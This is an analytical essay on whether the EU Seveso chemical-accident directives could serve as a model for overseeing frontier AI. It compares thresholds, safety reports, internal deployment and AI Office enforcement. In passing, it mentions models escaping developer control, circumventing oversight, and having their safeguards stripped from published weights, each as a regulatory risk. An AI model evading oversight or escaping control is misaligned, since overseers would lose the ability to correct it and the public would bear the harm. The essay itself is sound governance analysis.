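# The EU Seveso rules on major accidents as a model for overseeing frontier AI

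## What the Seveso Directives are and who has proposed a similar regime for AI

The Seveso Directives are the European Union's rules for preventing major accidents at industrial sites that hold dangerous substances, and for limiting the harm such accidents cause. They are named after a town north of Milan over which a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in July 1976. The third and current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is known as Seveso III. It covers about 11,000 sites across the Union, including refineries and chemical plants, according to Magenta's *Seveso, 50 years on* (2026). A company running such a site must tell the authorities which dangerous substances it holds, take every measure necessary to prevent a major accident, and be ready to prove it has done so.

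Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, poses a similar problem. A handful of companies run a technology that outsiders understand poorly, and an accident would mostly hurt people who do not work for those companies. Very few writers have asked directly whether the Seveso rules would work for frontier AI.

### The accident of 10 July 1976

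The plant stood in Meda, next to Seveso, and belonged to ICMESA, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, itself part of Hoffmann-La Roche. It made trichlorophenol, an ingredient for a disinfectant. Italian law required the plant to shut for the weekend, so on that Saturday the workers stopped a batch before the last distillation step had finished. Other parts of the site were already closing down, which reduced the load on the steam turbine and caused the exhaust steam that heated the reactor to rise from its usual 190 °C to about 300 °C. The operators had no gauge for the steam temperature. They shut off the steam and the stirrer as usual, but the overheated upper wall of the reactor went on heating the liquid beside it. Safety tests had indicated that a dangerous side reaction would start at 230 °C, but a slow decomposition in fact began at 180 °C. Seven hours later the reaction ran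 away and the relief valve opened. Six tonnes of chemicals settled over 18 square kilometres, including 15 to 30 kilograms of TCDD, an extremely toxic dioxin.

Nobody died in the release itself. Nearly 200 people soon developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and by 1978 the authorities had slaughtered more than 80,000 animals to keep the dioxin out of the food chain. The handling of the accident caused much of the political damage. Residents did not know what the factory made and had never thought of it as dangerous. ICMESA at first refused to admit that dioxin had escaped, at least a week passed before any public statement, and the evacuation of the worst-hit zone did not begin until 15 days after the release. The company did not fully understand the plant either, and was wrong by 50 degrees about its own reactor.

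Parts of the later law seem designed to address these problems. An operator must tell the authority which substances it keeps and in what quantity, and must do so before starting up a new site. People who live where a major accident could affect them must receive instructions on what to do if one happens, without having to ask.

### From 1982 to 2012

The first directive is named after the Seveso accident, but other accidents had also discredited the existing controls. The *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (Farmer, 2012) lists Flixborough in England (1974), Beek in the Netherlands (1975) and Velbert in Germany (1979). The Dutch, British and Italian governments were each preparing their own laws, and the European Commission wanted comparable procedures everywhere. In September 1976 a British advisory committee had proposed that companies notify the authorities of hazardous installations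 and survey the hazards, and its report influenced the draft. Most of the text went through quickly, but the duty towards neighbouring countries took a further 18 months because the French government feared it would set a precedent for its nuclear power stations. The Community adopted Directive 82/501/EEC in 1982.

Two disasters soon exposed gaps in the directive's coverage. In December 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. A 1987 amendment added substances to the directive's list and lowered the thresholds for others, including methyl isocyanate. In November 1986, chemicals from the Sandoz plant at Basel spilled into the Rhine, and a second amendment, in 1988, extended the directive to more warehouses and clarified what information the public should receive about them.

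The 1996 directive, Seveso II, grew out of a general review in which the Commission examined the 130 major accidents since 1982 and concluded that existing knowledge and proper management would have prevented 95 per cent of them. This finding matters for applying the model to AI because it implies that the industry already knew how to avoid most of its accidents. Seveso II made safety reports public, brought accident prevention into land-use planning, and gave authorities the power to prohibit the operation of a site whose reports were missing or deficient. An amendment in 2003 followed a cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania, a fireworks explosion at Enschede in the Netherlands and an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse. It extended the rules to more mining operations and tightened them for ammonium nitrate, explosives and carcinogens.

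Seveso III changed less. Its recitals list Buncefield, an English oil depot that exploded in 2005, alongside the disasters at Seveso, Bhopal, Basel, Enschede and Toulouse, but the European Parliament and Council (2012) judged the existing provisions adequate on the whole. Part of the revision only updates the list of substances to match the EU's new system for classifying chemicals. According to the Council of the EU, the main additions were stricter inspections and stronger rules on public information and participation, land-use planning and access to the courts. The new rules took effect on 1 June 2015.

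It is harder to say how well the regime has worked. Farmer reports that 98 per cent of operators of larger sites had filed a safety report by 2008. Public authorities were slower to draw up emergency plans for the areas around those sites. Their plans covered 34.4 per cent of the sites in 2002 and 68.1 per cent in 2005, which the Commission called "unacceptably low", and 91.3 per cent in 2008. Member states still reported 79 major accidents between 2006 and 2008. A 2008 study found that the rules had improved safety with little harm to competitiveness, but it was based on the views of affected companies in eight countries, so it is better evidence about competitiveness than about safety. Magenta reports that the Commission credits the directives with significantly reducing the risk of major accidents, but also cites the Lubrizol fire in Rouen in 2019 and the Leverkusen explosion in 2021 as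 reasons to stay vigilant.

### The duty to prove safety

All three directives require the operator to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The operator must also be able to prove that it has done so to the competent authority, the national body that oversees such sites. The authority may demand this proof at any time without first showing that the plant is dangerous. But it can close a site on safety grounds only if it finds the operator's measures seriously deficient, and the operator may appeal.

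The present Seveso rules prescribe little specific technology. They would not have required ICMESA to fit a thermometer to its steam line, but the company would have had to identify a runaway reaction as a possible accident, set out the conditions that could start one, and defend its safeguards to officials, who could ask what would happen if the steam were hotter than usual. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the same choice between principles and rules for frontier AI. Regulators could set a high-level principle, such as that systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Seveso's general duty is a principle in this sense, supplemented by rules on who falls under the law and what they must submit.

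Britain implements Seveso III through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), except for land-use planning, which it handles in planning law. In its guide to the regulations, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) interprets the duty to take "all measures necessary" as a high standard that still allows for proportionality, since nobody can remove every risk. Operators must reduce risks to people to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable", a test known as ALARP, and must use the best available technology against risks to the environment. They also pay for the time the authority spends on them.

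The table lists the main duties. They apply to the *establishment*, which is the whole location under one operator's control. The quantity of dangerous substances there determines whether it belongs to the lower or the upper tier.

| Duty | Who must act | Tier | Article of Seveso III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take all measures necessary, and prove it | Operator | Both | 5 |
| Notify the authority of the site and its substances | Operator | Both | 7 |
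| Write a major-accident prevention policy | Operator | Both | 8 |
| Submit a safety report | Operator | Upper | 10 |
| Prepare emergency plans | Operator on site, public authorities outside it | Upper | 12 |
| Take accident risk into account in land-use planning | Member state | Both | 13 |
| Inform the public | Operator and authorities | Both, with more detail for the upper | 14 |
| Report a major accident | Operator to the authority, member state to the Commission | Both | 16 and 18 |
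| Inspect sites, and prohibit use where measures are seriously deficient | Member state, through the competent authority | Both | 19 and 20 |

### Who has proposed something similar for AI

The EU already regulates frontier AI through the AI Act of 2024. Most of the Act concerns uses of AI, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts into four levels of risk, from prohibited practices to minimal risk. A separate part covers general-purpose models, the most capable of which are classed as models with systemic risk. These rules apply to the model itself, however customers use it, much as the Seveso rules apply to the presence of a substance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties of these models' providers as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.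 The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that companies had a year from then to comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. They can choose to show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the code writes a Safety and Security Framework on how it manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report on each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says signatories receive a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. That wording is loose, and CSET describes the benefit as a lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty.

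The only clear proposal for an AI law named after Seveso comes from Jacques Attali, a French economist and former presidential adviser, who has called for a "Digital Seveso" directive. It mainly addresses the environmental effects of data centres, including water use, waste heat, noise, soil contamination and carbon emissions. He wants a public register of all data centres above about one megawatt, a tax on high water consumption, a ban on new building where water is scarce, and a duty to feed surplus heat into district heating networks or greenhouses. Only one measure covers AI models themselves, a mandatory impact assessment for every model. He compares this to the environmental impact assessments that large industrial projects undergo, which belong to a different branch of EU law from Seveso. His register resembles Seveso's notification duty, but his list contains no general duty to prevent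 major accidents, no safety report and no accident reporting. He also dates the European rules to 1986, four years too late. He seems to use the name Seveso mainly to mean strict control of hazardous industry.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It cites COMAH, the British version of Seveso, for onshore petrochemical sites, alongside the rules for offshore installations, nuclear power and railways, as a precedent for letting companies choose their methods while a regulator judges the result. The paper does not examine COMAH's tiers, policies or notifications, and it takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. It also says that in these industries a regulator must approve the safety case before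 granting a licence to build or operate. This is broadly true of nuclear power, but a lawmaker who took it as a description of Seveso would end up copying a licensing system. Under COMAH, as HSE explains it, the authority examines the safety report, tells the operator its conclusions, and issues a prohibition if the measures are seriously deficient.

General appeals to dangerous industries are far more common, and they often leave out chemical plants. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws its lessons from nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likens access to an AI developer's records to the safety documentation of the nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) instead contrasts frontier AI with other fields, where engineers can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards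 that frontier AI does not yet have. In legal scholarship, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* comes closer to Seveso's own vocabulary by connecting the Act's idea of risk with ALARP, the test that HSE applies under COMAH. The regulator, the European Commission, has also begun to make such comparisons. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, relates the Code's measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. It takes from them a way of dividing responsibility within a firm, which a company could adopt under almost any regime.

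Some recent demands on AI companies resemble parts of Seveso but do not cite it as a model. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports that AI companies must prove they comply with safety rules to operate in the EU. Seveso likewise puts the burden of proof on the operator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sent US lawmakers a draft law that would let the government block the launch of a model. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the power would apply to models that risk killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. This is close to Seveso's power of prohibition, but the grounds for using it differ. The US government would have to find that the model is dangerous, whereas a Seveso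 authority can stop a site because the operator's precautions are seriously deficient or simply because the operator has not submitted its safety report.

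## Which sites are covered, and what the equivalent would be for AI

Annex I of Seveso III sets the quantities of dangerous substances that bring a site into the lower or upper tier. It lists 21 categories of hazard, such as acutely toxic substances, explosives and flammable gases, and 48 named substances or groups of substances. Most entries have two thresholds, in tonnes, one for each tier.

The thresholds vary widely because some substances are far more dangerous than others. The Seveso rules set the upper-tier threshold at 25,000 tonnes for petroleum products, 25 tonnes for chlorine, 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate (the gas that leaked at Bhopal) and one kilogram for dioxins such as TCDD.

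### The summation rule

With these thresholds alone, an operator could store a dozen dangerous substances, each just below its limit, and escape the law. Annex I closes this gap by adding fractions. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity q by the threshold Q for that substance, and the site is covered if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

The operator does this once with the lower-tier thresholds and once with the upper-tier ones. Take a site with 5 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia:

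| Substance | Quantity | Lower-tier fraction | Upper-tier fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 5 t | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/25 = 0.2 |
| Ammonia | 30 t | 30/50 = 0.6 | 30/200 = 0.15 |
| Sum | | 1.1 | 0.35 |

The site is lower-tier, even though neither gas reaches its own threshold. Adding the two together makes sense because both are toxic when inhaled. Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, so they do not add a substance that is only toxic to one that is only explosive.

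Whether a site is covered depends on the largest quantity of a dangerous substance likely to be present at any one time. Exceeding a threshold even briefly can bring a site under the directive, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). The conditions in which a substance is kept or used also matter. The document gives the example of a site that keeps 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature and uses another 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The operator must treat these as if they were different substances, and under the Annex I thresholds the 5 hot tonnes count as much towards the upper tier as the 5,000 cool ones.

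The directive also counts substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. ICMESA did not intend to make dioxin, but its reactor released at least 15 times the quantity that now puts a site in the upper tier.

### Tonnes and training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so the threshold corresponds to roughly a thousand such chips running for a year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. Providers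 of models above that level have duties on documentation and copyright, and the duties on systemic risk begin at 10^25.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification can therefore arrive before the model exists, much as a chemical company must give notice before it builds a new site. The provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Seveso likewise classifies a warehouse by the tonnage of dangerous substances it holds, regardless of safety measures such as sprinklers.

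Tonnage is nevertheless a better measure of possible harm than compute. A site cannot release more of a substance than it holds, and Annex I already adjusts for how dangerous each substance is. Compute measures what went into making a model, and its link to harm is indirect. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can do more damage. Each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually costs only about 1 per cent of the original run. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, while the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine stays the same.

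The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is imperfect but defend it as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate, a cloud provider can verify it, and a company can estimate it before training. Capability tests are more informative, but nobody can run them before the model exists. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) likewise would use compute only to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

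This reply is partly convincing, because tonnage is also only a filter. It determines which duties an operator has, but not which safety equipment to install, and it ignores what surrounds the site. The serious problem is that a filter can miss dangerous cases. Under the AI Act, a model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class however little compute it used, and the Commission can designate it. But as the Commission reads the present rules, a provider has to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold, so someone else has to notice a dangerous model trained with less. Seveso's Annex I instead requires the operator to assign an unclassified substance with similar accident potential to the closest existing category. A matching rule for AI would require developers to report any model that performs as well as those already covered, whatever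 its compute.

Annex I of the Seveso Directive sets absolute quantities, whereas a model qualifies under the AI Act if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the European Commission expects to move as the technology improves. A developer whose new model is well behind the most advanced ones could therefore argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even if an equally capable model qualified two years earlier. That is reasonable if society has adapted to the older capabilities in the meantime, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because a competitor has built a better one.

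### Would a summation rule help with several models?

The AI Act adds up compute within a model but not across a company's models. A developer with three separate models of 6 × 10^24 operations each would stay below the threshold, while a Seveso-style sum would put it at 1.8 times the threshold.

A combined total for several models would mean little. Two half-full tanks of chlorine can poison as many people as one full tank, but if neither of two models can plan a serious cyberattack, having both does not necessarily help.

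Adding up expected harm would be more sensible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a calculation for a single model, without reference to Seveso. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI, adds up the routes, and scales the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and less for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because users can copy them, retrain them and remove the safeguards. This adjustment resembles Seveso's treatment of hot and cool xylene.

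Suppose a regulator set a limit on the extra cyber damage that one company's models may cause. One model behind a public interface uses up 0.5 of the limit. A second would use up 0.4 behind the same kind of interface, but the company publishes its weights, which raises the figure by half to 0.6. The total is 1.1 times the limit, so the company is covered. This total could mislead, because criminals would mostly choose whichever model served them better, so adding the two figures would count some attacks twice. The inputs are also weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber parameters as illustrative and find the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a number.

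The case for a summation rule is stronger when models share a point of failure. A company may keep the weights of ten models on one network, where a single break-in could expose them all, or let several models work together with access to the same systems. In such cases the regulator would do better to assess all the company's models together, as the Seveso rules require for everything on a site.

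### Models used only inside a company

Under Seveso III, the duties begin when a dangerous substance is present or expected at a site, whether or not anyone sells it. The directive covers intermediates that a plant makes and uses up itself, as Union Carbide did with methyl isocyanate at Bhopal. By contrast, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market.

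The difference matters because AI companies use their newest models before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will keep some of their most advanced systems to themselves permanently, partly because automating AI research could put them further ahead of competitors. Internal versions can also be riskier. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs.

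It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI *system* into service, including for their own use, but it covers *models* only when they are placed on the market. Read literally, this exempts a model that stays inside the company. Pistillo argues against this reading by citing recital 97, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, which treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A frontier model in serious internal use is almost always part of such a system, with tools and permissions attached.

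The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But its next sentence, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This favours coverage, but not conclusively, because recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, notes. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. Using one model to develop the next commercial model might qualify, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

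Two research exceptions make it less clear when the Act applies. One covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial development does not qualify. The other covers research and testing before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, reads this exception as ending once internal deployment begins. Geography may be the harder obstacle, because the Act defines putting into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", and a company could run a model entirely in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if people in the Union use the system's output.

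The Code of Practice helps with models that a company intends to sell. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the main training run. Pistillo quotes a measure under which they may proceed with development or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the general Safety and Security Framework and reports of any serious incidents. The notification duty has a similar limit, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

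Two American states have gone further on this point. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send the authorities confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. New York also requires them to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper observe that the register lists the companies but not their internal models. A Seveso-style notification would list the models, including those still in training, so the regulator would know what to ask about.

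Keeping such a list up to date would be harder for AI than for a chemical plant. Seveso operators must give advance notice of any significant change in the quantity or nature of a substance, and the Seveso Expert Group suggests that a 10 per cent increase may often be significant. No comparable figure exists for a model that engineers retrain every week, connect to new tools and split into several versions. The Code requires an updated Model Report after a material change, but Kwon and Casper warn that a provider could dismiss each small change as immaterial even as the changes add up. A workable rule would compare the current model with the last version the regulator saw, rather than with the version immediately before it.

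### Duties that assume a fixed place

Several Seveso duties depend on an establishment having a boundary and neighbours. The most obvious objection to using the directive for AI is that an AI model has neither. Its weights are a file that someone can copy to another continent, and its users may be anywhere.

The objection is weaker when the developer keeps control of the model. The weights are then held in particular data centres, and the company can restrict access or switch the model off, even if customers use it remotely. The objection is much stronger once the developer publishes the weights. Seveso itself does not cover the transport of dangerous substances outside the site, which other laws regulate. But transporting chlorine reduces the amount left on site, and somebody is still responsible for the load, whereas published weights can be copied without limit and no operator can recall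 them. A Seveso-style duty would therefore have to be met before publication.

The AI Act also covers some companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission generally treats such a company as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's safeguards could take far less compute than that.

Land-use planning is the least useful of the place-based duties as a model for AI. The Seveso rules require member states to keep appropriate distances between hazardous sites and homes. This works because a toxic cloud thins out as it spreads, but a cyberattack does not weaken with distance. Planning rules could still protect people from a fire at a data centre, but that hazard comes from the building rather than the model.

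Seveso's rules on domino effects adapt better to AI. The authority identifies sites so close together that an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another, and their operators must exchange information about the hazards. The equivalent for AI would be technical dependence, as when two developers rent the same cloud infrastructure or hundreds of products depend on one model. The AI Act already requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The AI Office could go further by mapping these dependencies and telling companies about the ones they cannot see.

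The AI equivalent of Seveso's information for neighbours would need a different audience. The operator of an upper-tier site knows roughly which streets a release could reach, and the people there, including schools and hospitals, must receive safety instructions at least every five years. A leaflet for everyone a misused AI model might harm would go to most of the world and tell them little. It would be more useful to warn organisations that can act on the warning, such as hospitals and electricity companies when a new model can find flaws in the software they run. Seveso's duty to inform other member states about accidents that could cross a border would also carry over, and for AI it would apply in nearly every case.

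## Prevention policies and safety reports, for plants and for AI models

Every operator under Seveso III must write a major-accident prevention policy, which states the operator's aims and principles for controlling major-accident hazards. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report demonstrating that they have identified those hazards and taken the necessary measures. The AI Code of Practice has a similar pair of documents, the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report.

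### The prevention policy

Under Article 8, the prevention policy states the operator's aims, the role and responsibility of management, and a commitment to keep improving the control of hazards. A new site needs one before construction or operation begins, and the operator must review it at least every five years. Each country decides whether operators must send the policy to the competent authority, so an inspector may first see it during a visit.

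A prevention policy could easily consist only of good intentions, so the directive also requires a safety management system. Under Annex III, this system must cover organisation and staff, the identification of hazards, operating procedures and maintenance, changes to the plant, emergencies, the monitoring of performance, and audits. Lower-tier operators may use simpler arrangements that follow the same principles.

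The 1974 Flixborough accident shows why the list includes changes to the plant. Engineers had bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. Under Article 11, before an operator makes a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, it must review its policy, management system and safety report and tell the authority about any updates.

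### The safety report and one accident scenario

The safety report must show that the management system is in effect, that the operator has identified possible accident scenarios and taken measures against them, and that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the equipment are safe and reliable enough. It must also show that the operator has an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies and new building around the site. For each major scenario, Annex II requires the report to state the probability or the conditions in which it could occur.

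Take a fuel depot where a pipeline fills a large petrol tank. The hazard is the petrol, and the scenario is that the tank overflows, a cloud of vapour forms and something ignites it. The operator asks what could start this, such as a level gauge that sticks, and what would then prevent an overflow. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gauge sticks during filling once in ten years, that staff fail to notice one time in ten, and that a separate high-level switch, which should stop the flow automatically, fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is

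0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. Officials examining the report can ask how often staff test the switch and whether a single fault could disable both the gauge and the switch. At the Buncefield depot in 2005 the gauge stuck, and the switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Without the switch, the same calculation gives an overflow once in 100 years.

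For a new site, the report is due a "reasonable period" before construction or operation starts. The operator must review it at least every five years, after any major accident at the site, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justify it. The authority can also request a review.

### Examination, inspections and the power to close a plant

The authority must give the operator its conclusions on the report before a new site is built or starts operating. It must also inspect upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless it has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. It inspects whether or not the operator has submitted a report, partly to check that any report matches conditions on the site. At the depot, an inspector could ask staff to trigger the high-level switch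 and watch whether the flow stops. The authority has four months after an inspection to send the operator its conclusions, and must inspect again within six months if it found an important breach.

Article 19 requires the authority to prohibit use of a site if the operator's measures are seriously deficient. In judging this, the authority holds it against the operator if it ignored actions required by an earlier inspection. If the operator has only missed a paperwork deadline, the authority may prohibit use but does not have to. A prohibition can cover part of a site. If the depot's managers knew that the switch was broken and kept filling the tank, the authority could close that tank and leave the others in use.

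The Lubrizol plant in Rouen, which made lubricant additives, belonged to the upper tier, so it had to have a prevention policy, a safety report and an emergency plan. These did not prevent the fire there on 26 September 2019. The fire also burned part of a neighbouring warehouse, which stored Lubrizol products but was not a Seveso site. Nearly 10,000 tonnes of chemicals burned in all. Nobody died, but a long plume of black smoke crossed the city and the farmland beyond, and the authorities temporarily banned the sale of produce from many farms. Residents wanted to know what they had breathed in. The authorities took five days to publish a list of the products that had burned at Lubrizol, and such a list does not show what substances form when the products burn.

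In 2020 the French government began requiring safety reports for upper-tier sites to identify the types of decomposition products that a large fire could release. It also required operators to keep an up-to-date inventory of what they store, and tightened the rules for warehouses and flammable liquids. It promised 50 per cent more inspections by 2022 and set up a bureau to investigate industrial accidents. The fire had exposed a gap in the required contents of safety reports, even though fire is among the most familiar hazards in the industry.

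### The Framework and the Model Report

The Safety and Security Framework is the AI counterpart of the prevention policy. In it, a signatory of the Code of Practice describes how it assesses systemic risks, when it considers them acceptable, and who is responsible. The Model Report applies the framework to one model, much as a safety report applies the operator's policy to a site.

| Document | Covers | Who receives it | First due | Review |
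|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention policy | One establishment | Competent authority, where national law requires it | Before construction or operation | At least every five years |
| Safety report | One upper-tier establishment | Competent authority, and the public on request | Before construction or operation | At least every five years, and after major accidents or important new knowledge |
| Safety and Security Framework | All the provider's models with systemic risk | AI Office | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | At least every year |
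| Model Report | One model | AI Office | By release, with a possible delay of 15 working days | After material changes, and generally every six months for the company's most capable models |

AI companies must review their documents more often than chemical companies, which makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly. However, the first Model Report comes late, when the company has already trained the model and is about to sell it or is already selling it. A chemical plant's safety report can reach the authority while the operator can still change the design. The Code also binds only the companies that sign it, so it cannot oblige the AI Office to examine a report and reply before release.

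The Code sets out responsibilities in more detail than Article 8. The European Commission's October 2026 study lists four roles that a company must assign under the Code: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. For example, a board committee could oversee the risk, the head of research could own it, a chief risk officer could monitor it, and internal auditors could check the others' work. The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements would help with a fault like the one at Buncefield, where someone needed to check that a safeguard worked. But all four roles are within the company, whereas under Seveso an outside authority also checks the result.

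A Framework can also leave out much of what a company does, whereas a chemical operator's policy has to cover the whole site. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the Code and a Californian law. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### What the AI Office can do in late 2026

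The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026), its AI Office can now request information from providers, test their models, make them correct problems and take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can evaluate models before their release, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so it does not have to wait for the Model Report.

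The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

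The AI Office needs access to a model to detect safeguards that are documented but not in place. A regulation in force since 10 August governs this access. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, which cover the technical means of access and the selection of independent experts. According to the law firm CMS, the draft regulation would have let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and access to the hosting infrastructure. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 92* page requires each request to state its purpose, the reasons for it and the fine for refusing.

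These powers resemble a Seveso inspection, but the AI Act sets no minimum frequency for using them. A shortage of staff may limit oversight more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is not obviously too few for a handful of companies, but the staff have to assess systems that even the developers only partly understand. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also helps with enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

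The two regimes differ more in their power to stop an activity. A Seveso authority prohibits the *use* of an installation. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the market, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. If a model is still in training, or only employees use it, there may be nothing to withdraw. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and this power could cover such models. But the Act does not clearly empower it to halt a training run because the developer's precautions are poor. The Commission can also choose not to act, whereas Article 19 of the Seveso Directive obliges an authority to close a seriously deficient plant.

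### Safety cases for AI

The Code requires a Model Report to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and to state when that justification would no longer hold. This is close to the safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose, in which a developer starts from the assumption that its system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. The developer must explain why the tests its system passed are sufficient, not just list them. Following a company framework is not enough either. If the framework treats every model below some level of capability as safe, the developer has to defend that level in the safety case.

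The paper sketches a safety case for a model that anyone can use online. The case aims to show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. It argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below certain limits. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts on where those limits should lie, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The developer leaves a margin for better prompting, new tools and further training, and writes a new case once that margin is used up. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not present it as sufficient for a real model.

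Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases partly because writing out an argument exposes its gaps. But they report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in those industries worry that an inadequate safety case may give false assurance, because reviewing one well is difficult.

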